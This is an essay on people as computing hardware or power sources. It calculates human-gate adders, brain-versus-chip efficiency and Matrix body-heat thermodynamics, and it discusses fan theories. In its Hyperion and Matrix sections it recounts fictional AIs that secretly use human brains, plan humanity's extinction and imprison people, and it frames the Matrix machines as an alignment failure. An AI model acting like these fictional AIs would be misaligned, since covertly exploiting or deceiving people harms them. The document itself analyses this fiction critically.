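### An adder made of people

A small part of the machine is enough to check his judgement. Binary addition works from right to left, like ordinary addition, and carries a one when a column adds up to more than one. The circuit for a single column, called a full adder, takes the column's two digits, A and B, and the carry from the column to the right, C. It needs five gates, with one person acting as each gate. The table below gives each person's rule, and its last column shows the result when A, B and C are all one.

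| Person | Watches | Shows a one if | Result for 1 + 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A and B | they differ | 0 |
| Q | A and B | both are one | 1 |
| R | P and C | they differ | 1 (the digit to write down) |
| S | P and C | both are one | 0 |
| T | Q and S | either is one | 1 (the carry) |

The answer is 11, which is binary for three. Binary numbers with 32 digits, which go up to about 4.3 billion, need 32 such groups, or 160 people.

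Suppose each person takes one second to look and respond. Everyone in positions P and Q can act in the first second. The first group's S and T then take two more seconds, so its carry is ready after three. Each of the 31 later groups must wait for its neighbour's carry before its S and T take another two seconds, so the last carry appears after 3 + 31 × 2 = 65 seconds.

One clerk with a pencil can add two ten-digit numbers in perhaps half a minute. The 160 people spend nearly three hours between them on the same sum. Most of them are idle for most of that time, so a well-drilled crowd could use less time per sum by starting a new one every second, with extra people to hold the digits that are waiting. Each sum would then take at least 160 seconds of human time, about five times what the clerk needs.

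Mistakes make the comparison worse. If each person slips once in a thousand steps, about 15% of the sums will contain an error. Hackaday suggests that a human computer would need error correction. Giving each job to three people and taking the majority answer would triple the size of the crowd, but it would cut the error rate from one in a thousand steps to about three in a million, provided that people slip independently and the votes are counted correctly.

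A crowd uses far more energy than a computer to do the same arithmetic. At 100 watts each, 160 people use about a million joules in 65 seconds. That would run an 80-watt desktop computer for over three and a half hours, long enough to do 13 trillion additions at a modest rate of a billion a second.

Even a computer made of all eight billion people alive would be slower than a very small chip. At one gate operation a second each, they would perform eight billion operations a second and use 800 gigawatts of food energy. A chip with 100,000 gates and a clock that ticks 100 million times a second could perform up to ten trillion. If only one gate in a hundred did anything useful at each tick, the chip would still be more than ten times as fast. At its full rate, it would finish the emperor's 16 months of work in about 42 seconds.

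So people can serve as hardware in principle, and the idea at least makes sense for a ruler with an army and no electronics. A machine that already runs on chips would gain nothing by using people as switches, because it would have to feed whole bodies while leaving almost everything their brains can do unused. Any serious case for human hardware therefore has to involve using whole brains as processors, as in Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels.

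## Human brains as borrowed processors in Hyperion

The American novelist Dan Simmons published *Hyperion* in 1989 and followed it with *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997). In the first two books, most of humanity belongs to the Hegemony, an interstellar society that relies on a community of AIs called the TechnoCore, or the Core. The Core has given people the farcaster, a doorway that takes them instantly to another planet. Its users can't build one or explain how it works, and very few know what the Core gets in return.

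*Evolution and Neuroethics in the Hyperion Cantos* (Shea, 2015) explains that by the start of the series the AIs are already using human neurons for their own processing. According to *Re* (Jim F., 1999), a mailing-list post that also suggests *The Matrix* borrowed the idea, the AIs live in the higher-dimensional spaces that the farcaster network creates. From there they timeshare the brains of the people who use the farcaster doors, without asking them. Early computers used timesharing to serve many users, giving each a slice of the machine's time, and in Hyperion the travellers' brains take the place of the computer.

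The mailing-list post is weak evidence about the novel, but it matches Shea on the main point and fits how the story turns out. Meina Gladstone, who leads the Hegemony, comes to believe that the Core is inside the farcaster network and plans to wipe out humanity. She orders every portal destroyed, and civilisation collapses on many of the planets that depended on them.

The second device is the cruciform, a cross-shaped parasite that attaches to a person's body and revives them after death. In *Hyperion*, a priest finds a small tribe whose members have been revived so many times that they have become sexless and dull-witted. By the time of the *Endymion* books, nearly three centuries after the portals fell, the Catholic Church governs through a state called the Pax, whose power depends on the immortality that cruciforms provide. The Church works secretly with the Core. According to Jim F.,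 the parasite slowly destroys people's minds but keeps their brains alive as organic processors.

### Which AIs want to keep people

The Core has three main factions, and summaries of the novels disagree about their aims. Shea writes that the Ultimates want to build an Ultimate Intelligence that will one day absorb everything, including them. The Stables and the Volatiles want to survive as individuals. They can do that by remaining parasites on humanity, or by destroying it and finding something else to run on.

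Jim F. attributes the cruciform to the Volatiles, as a way to tame unpredictable humans while still using their brains. This is hard to reconcile with *The Fall of Hyperion*, in which an AI named Ummon explains that the Volatiles want to "end the symbiosis by cutting out the parasite", meaning humankind. A faction with that aim would have little reason to preserve human brains, so the Stables are more likely to want to keep using them.

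Aenea, the heroine of the last two books, thinks the AIs are the parasites. According to Shea, she traces them to programs like those in Tierra, a real experiment of the early 1990s in which the biologist Thomas Ray let small programs compete for processor time and copy themselves. The winners dropped their own copying code, which took up resources, and used their neighbours' code instead. In her account, their descendants got better at living off one another and the computers' owners, and eventually began using the owners' neurons.

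This gives the Core a motive that has little to do with efficiency, so the novels don't really claim that brains make the best processors. A parasite lives on whatever host is within reach, and its ancestors' habits limit what it tries next. Shea adds that some of the AIs come to see their way of life as hugely inefficient, because each spends massive resources just to stay where it is.

### Brains that fly ships

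Writers had put human brains into machines long before Simmons, usually to run a spaceship. In Philip K. Dick's "Mr. Spaceship" (1953), the military wants a living mind at the controls of a warship, and an elderly professor volunteers his brain. Once in control, he flies the ship away to carry out a plan he had not mentioned to the military.

Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang* began as a short story in 1961 and became a book in 1969. Its heroine, Helva, is born with a sound mind and a body that cannot support her. Rather than let her die, her parents choose to have her sealed for life in a metal shell, with machinery in place of limbs. She grows up to pilot a starship, which she experiences as her own body, and has to work off her debt to the authorities for her care and equipment.

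The Hegemony's citizens don't consent to the use of their brains, don't know about it and have no say in it. Dick's professor consents, at least to the operation. Helva's parents consent for her because the alternative is her death, and the debt then keeps her at work, but she knows what she is doing and for whom, and she has a say in who travels with her.

The purpose is also different. A ship's brain perceives, steers and makes decisions, much as it would in a human body, so it needs good connections to the sensors and engines but no reprogramming. The Core wants the neurons for calculations that have nothing to do with their owner, which are much harder to get from a brain.

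### Operations per watt

Comparing a brain with a chip requires an estimate of the brain's computing power, since no direct measurement exists. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and reviewed several ways of making this estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He measured computing power in floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation.

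The method he trusted most starts from the brain's wiring. Neurons send one another brief electrical pulses through their synapses. An estimator counts the synapses, multiplies by how often a pulse arrives at each, and allows some amount of arithmetic for every arrival. In a version by the physicist Max Tegmark, which Carlsmith cites, there are 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and every neuron fires about once a second:

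10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 1 = 10¹⁵ operations per second

That is a million billion. Published estimates of this kind differ mainly in the assumed number of synapses and firing rate, but some are based on much more arithmetic per pulse. Ray Kurzweil, for example, assumed a thousand calculations per pulse, to cover interactions within a neuron's branches, and arrived at 10¹⁹.

Another method estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from a part of the brain or nervous system whose job engineers can roughly reproduce. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work needs a billion calculations a second, and scaled that up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave such estimates less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical.

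Carlsmith found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. NIST's figure of a billion billion operations, or 10¹⁸, is ten times the top of his main range. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns readers not to rely heavily on any of these numbers.

The Rubin GPU, an AI processor that NVIDIA lists as in full production, is a fair choice for the chip. Its speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. It performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers, which are very crude because they allow only 16 different values. NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵, but that figure relies on skipping some of the arithmetic.

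A 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 of these chips, so each one's share of the site's power is 2.5 kilowatts. 3dtested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives roughly 1.8 kilowatts for the GPU alone, though that figure comes from early guidance. The 2.5-kilowatt figure is better for comparison with a whole person because it includes the power used around the chip, just as a person's 100 watts includes the power used by the body around the brain. At 2.5 kilowatts, a Rubin performs 1.6 × 10¹² operations per second per watt in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.4 × 10¹³ in 4-bit.

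| Estimate for one brain (operations per second) | Per watt, brain alone (20 W) | Per watt, whole body (100 W) | Whole body against 16-bit Rubin | Whole body against 4-bit Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | chip 16 times better | chip 140 times better |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹³ | person 6 times better | chip 1.4 times better |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | person 625 times better | person 71 times better |

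The chip wins easily at the low end of the range and loses easily at the high end. In the middle, the result depends on how much arithmetic precision is needed to imitate a synapse, which nobody knows. A whole person matches the chip at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and at 1.4 × 10¹⁵ in 4-bit. Carlsmith's best guess lies between these two figures.

Counting only the brain's 20 watts makes its figures five times better. At the middle estimate, they are then 31 times better than the chip's in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.6 times better in 4-bit. But a brain without a body would need life support, which is unlikely to use less power than the body it replaces.

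Chips are also improving quickly. Carlsmith's example in 2020 was NVIDIA's V100, which performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second and drew roughly 300 watts. By the middle estimate, a whole person would have been about 30 times as efficient. That lead has since fallen to about six times in the same kind of arithmetic.

### Why the comparison flatters the brain

Carlsmith was estimating how large a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. The Core would instead need to know how much of its own computing a brain could do. Carlsmith compares his project to looking at an old bridge to work out how many bricks a new one would take. One can ask this even if the old bridge is made of steel, but if 100,000 bricks would be enough to replace it, that doesn't mean taking it apart would yield 100,000 bricks.

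The two quantities can be far apart in ordinary arithmetic. The clerk in the previous section took about half a minute to add two ten-digit numbers, which at 100 watts uses 3,000 joules. Rubin's 64-bit arithmetic can handle numbers of that length and does 33 trillion operations a second, so the clerk uses about 40 trillion times as much energy per sum.

That comparison is unfair to the clerk, because very little of his brain's activity went into the sum. He was also seeing, breathing, sitting upright and probably thinking about other things. A machine that used his brain for vision or balance might get much more out of it. The comparison would then be with chips running a program for vision or balance, though, and such a program need not work the way a brain does. Carlsmith's figure is an amount of computing power that would probably be enough, and the real minimum for a given task could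 be far lower.

Some considerations favour the brain. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has all the memory and internal communication it needs, which real machines often lack, and chips rarely reach the speeds on their specification sheets. The Rubin's actual speed in use would be lower than the table's figure, perhaps by a factor of two or more. A correction of that size could change the result in the middle row, but it is tiny compared with the gap between matching a brain and programming one.

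A computer keeps its program separate from its circuits, so the same circuits can run a weather forecast and then a payroll. In a brain, much of what would count as the program is in the strength of the connections between neurons. These strengths change as a person learns, and a new skill can take weeks or years to acquire. Running an arbitrary program on a brain would mean setting a great many connections directly without ruining what they did before.

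Speed is another difficulty. According to one estimate that Carlsmith cites, neurons fire on average about five times a second. The brain makes up for this by having billions of neurons active at once, which helps with jobs that divide into many independent parts but not with jobs where each step has to wait for the one before, as in the human adder.

Nobody knows how to write such a program. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation of the worm behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of the chip, but still could not work out how it organised its work. The Core might know far more than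 present-day neuroscientists, but a story that assumes such knowledge gives no reason to expect that anyone will have it.

### Getting signals in and out

Even a machine that understood the brain perfectly would need a connection to it. Neuralink's first human implant, which a paralysed man received in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes. The Utah array, an older design that many laboratories use, has about 100. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the Neuralink device has one electrode for every 84 million of them. An implant with a hundred times as many electrodes would still have one for every 840,000.

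Neuralink reported that its first user could control a computer cursor at about 8 bits per second. This figure measures only how much of his intention reaches the computer, and the electrodes collect far more raw data. At 8 bits per second, one megabyte of results would take eleven and a half days to leave the brain. A Rubin chip can send a megabyte to a neighbouring chip in under a microsecond.

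Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it. Carlsmith notes that researchers cannot stimulate all the synapses of even a single neuron at once. One of his sources gives a total of 240 trillion synapses in the brain. Even if each of 1,024 electrodes could set the strength of a thousand synapses a second, which no existing device comes close to doing, loading a brain with a new program would take more than seven years.

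The Core could use the brain as it is, without rewriting anything. It would send signals in, record the activity they caused, and train a separate program to extract something useful from it, as some laboratories do with neurons in dishes. This is probably the most workable version of Simmons's idea, but it still needs a fast connection in both directions, and a living person's brain would respond differently to the same signal depending on what the person was doing. The separate program would also need chips, and the Core would have to show that the brain improved on what those chips could do alone.

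Simmons solves the problem of access with the farcaster, which reaches into a traveller's brain without surgery. The Core also doesn't have to feed the people whose brains it uses. Criminals who secretly run their programs on thousands of home computers benefit even though a data centre would be more efficient, because the owners pay for the electricity. Similarly, even a poor processor might be worth having if the Core built the farcasters for other reasons and needed very few extra resources to use the brains.

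However, a brain doesn't sit idle overnight as a home computer does, and neurons carrying the Core's signals cannot do their owner's work properly at the same time. Light use would give the Core little computing power, while heavy use ought to cause lapses, confusion or seizures, which the Hegemony's doctors would eventually notice. The Core has to keep this secret, because people can cut it off by destroying the doors, as Gladstone does. It would not run that risk with its own computers, which may be the Volatiles' best argument.

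## The Matrix and people as batteries

The machines in *The Matrix* (1999), which Lana and Lilly Wachowski wrote and directed, use people for the energy in their bodies, whereas the AIs in *Hyperion* use them for their brains. *The Matrix* is probably the best-known picture of people as fuel, and SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix, The* credits it with bringing major themes of written science fiction to a wider public. The film's hero, a programmer who calls himself Neo, discovers that his life in 1999 is a computer simulation, the Matrix. His real body, with cables plugged into it, lies in a pod of liquid about two centuries later.

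### What the films claim

Morpheus, who leads a small crew of escaped people, tells Neo that people created AI early in the twenty-first century and then fought a war with it, according to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*. He doesn't know who struck first. The machines depended on solar power, so people "scorched the sky" to block the sun, and the machines turned to human bodies for power instead.

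According to Morpheus, the human body produces more electricity than a 120-volt battery and "over 25,000 BTUs" (about 26 million joules) of heat. The machines combine this with "a form of fusion", the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the sun, and so, he says, have all the energy they will ever need. They grow people in endless fields and feed the liquefied dead to the living. The Matrix keeps the sleeping people under control, and Morpheus holds up a battery to show Neo what it has turned them into.

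*The Animatrix* (2003), a set of nine animated shorts, tells the story of the war. Ward, in *Science Behind the Fiction*, quotes its list of what the machines take from the body as "bioelectric thermal and kinetic energy". Morpheus had not mentioned kinetic energy, the energy of movement. According to Matrix Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, the machines built an early version of the power plant on a huge floating artillery platform during the war, so on this account the batteries began as an emergency measure.

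In *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), set 60 years after the third film, the machines' need for power drives the plot. Screen Rant explains that a truce had allowed people to leave the Matrix, and the resulting power shortage led to a civil war among the machines. A program called the Analyst then ran a new version of the Matrix. He values Neo and Trinity, the woman Neo loves, because they generate far more electricity than other people when he keeps them close together inside it.

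*Resurrections* makes it hard to argue that Morpheus was simply mistaken about the batteries, because its machines run short of power when people leave. Viewers could more easily suppose so before this sequel. Morpheus admits to having only "bits and pieces of information" about the war, and Game Rant thought the batteries were probably free humanity's best guess at what the machines were doing.

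### What a sleeping person could supply

Neither of Morpheus's figures gives an amount of power. Voltage measures how hard a source pushes electric charge, not how much energy it holds. Fourteen nine-volt smoke alarm batteries connected end to end reach 126 volts but hold far less energy than one 12-volt car battery.

The heat figure lacks a length of time, as WhatCulture's *The Matrix*, a list of trivia about the film, points out. In joules, 25,000 BTU is about 26.4 million. A resting person's metabolic power is about 100 watts, so the time needed to give off that much heat is:

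26.4 million J ÷ 100 W = 264,000 s ≈ 73 hours

WhatCulture also calculates that a person would take nearly three days to give off 25,000 BTU, using a resting rate of 356 BTU an hour. If Morpheus meant 25,000 BTU a day, each sleeper would give off 305 watts and need about 6,300 kilocalories of food daily, more than most people eat in two days. If he meant 25,000 BTU an hour, each sleeper would give off 7.3 kilowatts, as much as five electric room heaters. His figure is right for three days, but he gives no reason to use that period.

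Very little of this heat could become electricity. With the body at 37°C (310 K) and its surroundings at 20°C (293 K), the Carnot limit is:

1 − 293/310 ≈ 5.5%

The machines could therefore get at most 5.5 watts of electricity from each person's 100 watts of heat. A real engine that reached 70% of this limit would deliver a little under 4 watts. The 5.5-watt figure is a high estimate, because body heat normally leaves through skin a few degrees cooler than the core. The machines could perhaps avoid that loss by piping warm blood past the engine.

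The scorched sky might help the machines by making the air colder. On his blog, the science-fiction writer Mike Brotherton (2009) wonders why a world without sunlight hasn't frozen. If the air outside the power plant were at −50°C, the Carnot limit would rise to 28%, and each person could supply up to 28 watts. The machines would need very good insulation to keep the sleepers warm and make all their heat leave through the engine.

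Bioelectricity would not add to the total. The voltages in nerves and muscles come from the same food as the heat, and a machine that drained them would interfere with the heart and brain. Movement would be more promising, since the Carnot limit does not apply to muscles. Someone who cycles hard for eight hours at 60 to 70 watts averages 20 to 23 watts over the day, about four times what a heat engine could get from a resting body in an ordinary room. But that person needs extra food, and the sleepers in the film don't move. When Neo leaves his pod, his muscles have wasted away and the crew has to rebuild them.

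At 100 watts each, eight billion people give off 0.8 terawatts (trillion watts) of heat. That is about 4% of the world's current energy use, which is roughly 600 exajoules a year, or an average of 19 terawatts. The heat could generate at most 44 gigawatts of electricity, equal to the output of 44 large power stations and a little over 1% of the world's electricity generation of about 3.5 terawatts.

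The machines could grow more people. A commenter on Mike Brotherton's blog calculated that 100 billion sleepers would give off 10 terawatts, which he compared with the energy use of human civilisation in 1982. Even if the machines converted this heat to electricity at the Carnot limit, it would supply only about a sixth of the world's present electricity. Supplying all of it would take about 640 billion people.

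These figures also leave out the energy needed to run the pods. The machines would have to use the 5.5 watts from each person to pump fluids, remove waste, drive the robots that tend the sleepers and simulate a convincing late-twentieth-century city. It would take 15 people to power a single 80-watt desktop computer.

### Food and fusion

A bigger problem is that the sleepers need food and, by conservation of energy, can't give out more energy than they take in from it. Ward compares the power plant to a Ponzi scheme for that reason. A resting person's food supplies about 97 watts. If the machines burned the food in a power station that turned 35% of the food's energy into electricity, they would get 34 watts, about six times the most they could get from the sleeper's heat in a 20°C room. Drying the food would use some of that gain, but the machines would no longer need the pods, the robots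 or the simulation.

Ward concludes that the machines would do better to let everyone die and burn the food instead of feeding it to them. A contributor to *Why use humans as batteries in The Matrix*, a discussion on Physics Forums, makes the same argument and suggests burning the bodies as well. One objection in the thread is that a living person supplies energy for 80 years, while a body can be burned only once.

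A person at rest gives off about 250 billion joules of heat over 80 years, some 420 times the energy that Cole estimated for a whole body. All of that heat comes from food that the machines could have burned instead.

Feeding the dead to the living can't replace outside food. By Cole's estimate, one body contains enough energy to feed one resting person for 72 days, if nothing is wasted. If the sleepers had no other food, about one in 72 would have to die every day to feed the rest, and the population would halve every 50 days. Of eight billion people, only one would be left after about four and a half years.

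If the population stayed level instead, there would be only one dead body for each new person, as Mike Brotherton's blog notes. That body would supply about a quarter of one per cent of the food a sleeper needs over an 80-year life, so nearly all the food would have to come from somewhere else.

With the sun blocked, the only other energy source Morpheus mentions is fusion, which could power lamps to grow crops for the sleepers. Even if the lamps and crops turned 5% of the electricity into food, which is a generous assumption, each sleeper would need 1,940 watts from the fusion plant and return at most 5.5 watts. If the machines could make food with no losses at all, they would still put in 97 watts for every 5.5 they got back. Fusion therefore explains how the sleepers could eat, but makes them useless as a power source. Brotherton suspects that someone added the line about fusion to the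 script after hearing this kind of objection.

Nuclear fuel also holds far more energy per kilogram than anything a body can burn. Dedoimedo, a website that examines the film's science, gives 30 to 80 million megajoules per kilogram for fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, which powers existing reactors. One kilogram therefore holds as much energy as 120 to 320 people give off as heat in 80 years of rest, and a kilogram of fusion fuel holds even more.

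The machines have other options. Ward suggests towers that reach above the clouds to collect sunlight, and a commenter on Brotherton's blog suggests geothermal energy. Geothermal energy fits the film well, since the crew's operator says it is still warm deep underground, where the last human city lies, and the machines can evidently dig.

Even if the machines needed warm bodies, they would have little reason to use ordinary humans. Brotherton's commenters propose cows, shapeless blobs designed for the purpose, or people bred without higher brain functions. None of these would rebel or need a simulated city to keep them quiet.

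### Were the people first meant to be processors?

Many fans believe that the original script gave the machines a better reason to keep humans, which was to use their brains as processors. In this account, the studio changed the processors to batteries because it thought audiences would not understand the original idea. If so, the film began as a story about humans as hardware.

The evidence for this is weak. Game Rant reports that the Wachowskis have said they planned a neural network made of people, but it cites no interview and describes the studio's motive as a rumour. Screen Rant says the Wachowskis revealed in a DVD commentary that they "originally had a different idea", but it doesn't report what the idea was. *Animals in The Matrix*, a newsletter article from Slaughter Free America, is more useful because its writer looked for proof. The writer found nothing to support the belief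 but still thought it made some sense.

According to WhatCulture, the script went through 14 drafts over five and a half years, but the core of the story stayed the same. Keanu Reeves, who played Neo, recalled an early draft in which a person's sex inside the Matrix could differ from their sex outside it, and he thought the studio "wasn't ready for that version". According to SlashFilm's *The Meaning Of The Matrix Was Much More Direct In Early Drafts*, this applied to a crew member named Switch. The processor story has no comparable named witness, and none of the articles that repeat it cites a dated draft, which would settle the matter.

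The part of the story about confused audiences may have a real source. In an *American Cinematographer* article on the film, Probst (1999) quotes Lana Wachowski as saying that hardly anybody in Hollywood understood the script and that people found it "too complicated and too dense". She was talking about the script as a whole. In the same article, the film's cinematographer, Bill Pope, describes the machines as putting people in pods and "using them as batteries". Repeated retelling could have turned Wachowski's remark into a story about processors, though nobody has shown that it did.

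The best reason to take the belief seriously is "Goliath", a short story by the English writer Neil Gaiman. JWE reports in *Neil Gaiman’s “Goliath”* that Gaiman wrote it for the film's official website after reading the script. Author Wars' *Goliath*, a bibliographic listing, dates the story to 1998, the year before the film came out.

Matrix Resolutions' *Matrix Comics* summarises a story narrated by a seven-foot-tall bookkeeper in London, who sees the world around him melt away. A man in horn-rimmed glasses tells him that a missile has hit a central processing unit made up of 200,000 people connected in parallel. A backup group soon takes over, and the narrator relives the previous 20 minutes. He later comes to believe that he and everyone else are processors or "cheap memory chips" for a computer the size of the world. The machines feed them a shared dream to keep them happy and leave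 them only a tiny part of their brains to dream with.

Aliens are attacking the machines, which run the simulation faster while they look for a response. The narrator lives through ten years in 37 minutes, a speed-up of about 142,000 times. Neurons that normally fire five times a second would have to fire about 700,000 times a second, far faster than any neuron can. The machines also want the narrator for labour. They have designed him to pilot a spacecraft against the aliens and don't plan to bring him back.

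Matrix Resolutions suggests that Gaiman's description could be what the Wachowskis first intended Morpheus to say. Gaiman may have read a draft in which people were processors, or he may have read about batteries, found them implausible and written something he liked better.

Others proposed the same fix without claiming to know about an earlier script. Jim F.'s post of 10 April 1999, ten days after the American release, quotes a reader named Jason Plog, who called his version a "protective rewriting" of the film. In Plog's version, the machines use people as processors instead of batteries. He hoped a sequel would reveal that the Matrix existed to keep the brains sane enough to work. He accepted that the machines could do the processing themselves, and thought they used people because people were conveniently available.

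On his blog, the screenwriter John August also complained about the batteries and suggested a different use for people. A commenter on Brotherton's blog rewrote Morpheus's speech so that people destroy the machines' chips with an electromagnetic pulse instead of blocking the sun. This version has the advantage of explaining why the machines can't simply use chips.

Having the machines use people as processors instead of batteries is an easy fix to think of, so the idea's popularity is weak evidence that it appeared in the early drafts. "Goliath" does show that a writer who had read the script associated processors with the film from the start. It is unclear whether the Wachowskis ever did.

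### Where Neo learned physics

Plog's suggestion appeared in a thread on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped technology would free people from ageing, death and other limits. Several members later wrote about the risks of AI, and they objected to more in the film than the batteries.

Robin Hanson, who was about to become an economics professor, saw the film because people on the list were excited about it. In *Matrix Shmatrix*, Hanson (1999) found it absurd that the machines would grow people for energy and then build a virtual world to distract them. He also wondered why they chased intruders through the simulation when they could have deleted the relevant files, and why machines that ran the Earth could not find a hidden city on it. He granted that the film might be an engrossing cartoon, but thought it "hardly a fruitful basis for thinking about the future".

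Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would become one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, replied 44 minutes later. He thought a sequel could explain all these holes by making the machines insane, and could then introduce a sane AI as a good character. That would work as a plot, but an insane machine might do anything, so the film would no longer give any reason to expect people in pods rather than some other strange result.

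Members of the list discussed the subject again in March 2000, when Stirling Westrup suggested two ways to make sense of the battery story. In one, the machines want some people to be free and have planted false beliefs in them. In the other, the escaped people are still inside a simulation, whose designers chose its physical laws to make the battery story true. Yudkowsky added a third possibility in a short comic dialogue, that the physics taught inside the Matrix is false. Neo objects that human batteries would break the laws of physics, and Morpheus's questions make him realise that he learned those laws at an elementary school in the Matrix.

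In November 2000 another member, Gina Miller, asked whether the machines could have found a better source of energy than people. Yudkowsky said yes, and called the concept "silly" because all human body heat is recycled solar energy. This is the conservation argument. People get their energy from plants, or from animals that eat plants, and plants get theirs from sunlight, which the machines no longer have.

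Yudkowsky still tried to make sense of the story. He suggested that hybrids of humans and AIs might have built the pods before the war, with a power source that worked only to support the person inside. The machines would then need people to get at the energy. This would also explain why the Matrix's own guards can't rewrite it, since they would not understand its code. He admitted that the line about fusion contradicted this explanation, because the machines already had another source of power. He added that Morpheus, who had also gone to school in the Matrix, could be wrong about physics.

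Yudkowsky used the joke again in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his online novel about a scientifically minded Harry Potter, which includes some parodies of other stories. jarofghosts (2013) reposted the scene in June of that year under the title *The Matrix*. This time Neo politely interrupts the speech about the liquefied dead to object that the human body is an extremely inefficient source of energy. Morpheus asks where he heard about thermodynamics and suggests that the machines tell elegant lies. When Neo asks for a real physics textbook, Morpheus tells him there isn't one, because the universe doesn't run on mathematics.

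The joke's point about evidence is fair, because someone who has spent a whole life in a simulation knows only the laws that its designers chose, and can't use them to judge what is possible outside. But two of Neo's new crewmates, Tank and Dozer, were born in the real world, and the crew keeps a hovercraft running there. They could check with a heater and a thermometer whether energy is conserved, and they could measure how much energy a body gives off. Only Westrup's second repair avoids this problem, by putting the hovercraft inside a simulation too. In that case, the film never shows what a real machine or pod would be like.

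### Reasons other than energy

The calculation counts only against energy as a motive, and some defenders of the film have looked for another. Wheeler (2017) makes the most developed attempt in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?* He agrees that people are a terrible source of power, but argues that the machines use them as batteries because the machines' own laws would otherwise require killing everyone.

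Wheeler starts from a scene in the third film, *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003). A program named Rama-Kandra loves his daughter, who is also a program, but explains that machine society deletes any program without a purpose. Wheeler guesses that the machines adopted this law early on, because programs can copy themselves without limit and would otherwise use up all available resources. Once the machines controlled the world's people, they had to decide what purpose people served.

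Wheeler thinks some machines would have wanted to remove a dangerous enemy. Others would have objected to killing prisoners and former allies, or would still have had their original makers' rules against killing people. In his view, an attempt at genocide would have risked a civil war. Using people to generate power solved the problem by giving every person a legal purpose, since anyone alive can do it, whatever their skills. The simulation gave the machines a prison that few inmates would try to leave. He compares the arrangement to the legal fictions that human courts use to reach a result they want.

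Wheeler's theory explains why the machines keep people even though fusion could power everything. It also explains an odd detail from Agent Smith, one of the programs that guard the Matrix, who tells Morpheus that its first version was a perfect world in which nobody suffered. Wheeler takes this as a sign that the machines were trying to be kind, but they may have had a simpler reason, since contented captives are easier to manage.

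The theory's weakest point is the law itself. Rama-Kandra describes it as a rule for programs, and Wheeler extends it to people and adds the threat of civil war. The theory also fits badly with *Resurrections*, in which people leaving their pods causes a shortage of power. If fusion could have run all of machine society, their leaving would have created only a legal problem.

Other defenders replace the law with a built-in rule. One suggestion in the Physics Forums thread is that the machines' programming forbids them to destroy humanity, so they make what use of people they can. An objection in the same thread is that the machines now grow people, which a rule against killing would not require. In November 2000, Yudkowsky advised that a sequel should forget the batteries and present the Matrix as a deranged reading of one of the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey, in this case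 a law about preserving human civilisation. Screen Rant describes a similar fan theory in which the Matrix is a wildlife preserve.

*Lana Wachowski is doing a new Matrix movie*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, offers a version of the story that does explain why the machines grow humans. It treats the machines as a failed attempt at alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intended. Their makers might have given them a provisional goal of ensuring that a large population of humans, in the strict biological sense, always exists. Machines with that goal would have to replace people who died, and might well keep the living in pods, where they are easy to count and protect.

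This is a more coherent reason for the pods than energy, but the machines would no longer be using people for anything. They would use power to keep the sleepers alive because doing so met a goal. The criticism that people are a poor source of power would no longer apply, but someone would have to explain how the machines came to have such a goal.

A different defence is that the battery is a metaphor. Morpheus asks what the Matrix is and answers "Control" before he mentions turning people into batteries. On this view, the pods stand for a society that lives off people's effort and hides this from them, much as the burning mouth in *Metropolis* stands for a factory that wears out its workers. SlashFilm notes that *Resurrections* jokes about such readings. In one scene, writers argue over whether the story is about trans politics, crypto-fascism or capitalist exploitation. Lilly Wachowski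 has said that the original came from a desire for transformation, which fits Neo's escape from the pod better than it fits the power plant.

The metaphor doesn't depend on how much heat a body gives off, and it probably explains why the image has lasted. Viewers easily understand a battery as a cheap, interchangeable object that its owner uses up and replaces. But the films also present people as a literal power source, with figures in the first film and a power shortage in the fourth. Someone who finds the metaphor true of modern institutions has learned something about how people treat one another, but has no reason to expect a machine to run on body heat.

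## Robots that eat and devices that run on body heat

Engineers have built machines that run on energy sources including plants, flies, sewage and human body heat. The most ambitious project was a military robot called EATR, which became famous in July 2009 when news reports claimed it would eat human corpses, something its makers had never proposed.

### A robot that gathers its own firewood

Robotic Technology Inc., a small Maryland company run by Robert Finkelstein, came up with the idea for the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) in 2003. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later paid for its development, which cost $850,000 according to Biodiesel Magazine's *Biomass robot project progresses*. The company wanted a ground vehicle that could patrol remote places such as the mountains of Afghanistan without fuel deliveries. According to the company's *Brief Project Overview*,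 solar power alone is too weak for most ground vehicles, so the robot would have to forage for fuel.

Cameras, lasers and other sensors would look for vegetation near the vehicle, and software would identify anything worth burning. A robotic arm would cut it up with a tool such as a circular saw and load it into a furnace. The furnace would power an engine that drives a generator, and a battery would store the electricity. The overview also describes how the robot might come across a dumpster by chance and learn that dumpsters are good places to find paper and cardboard.

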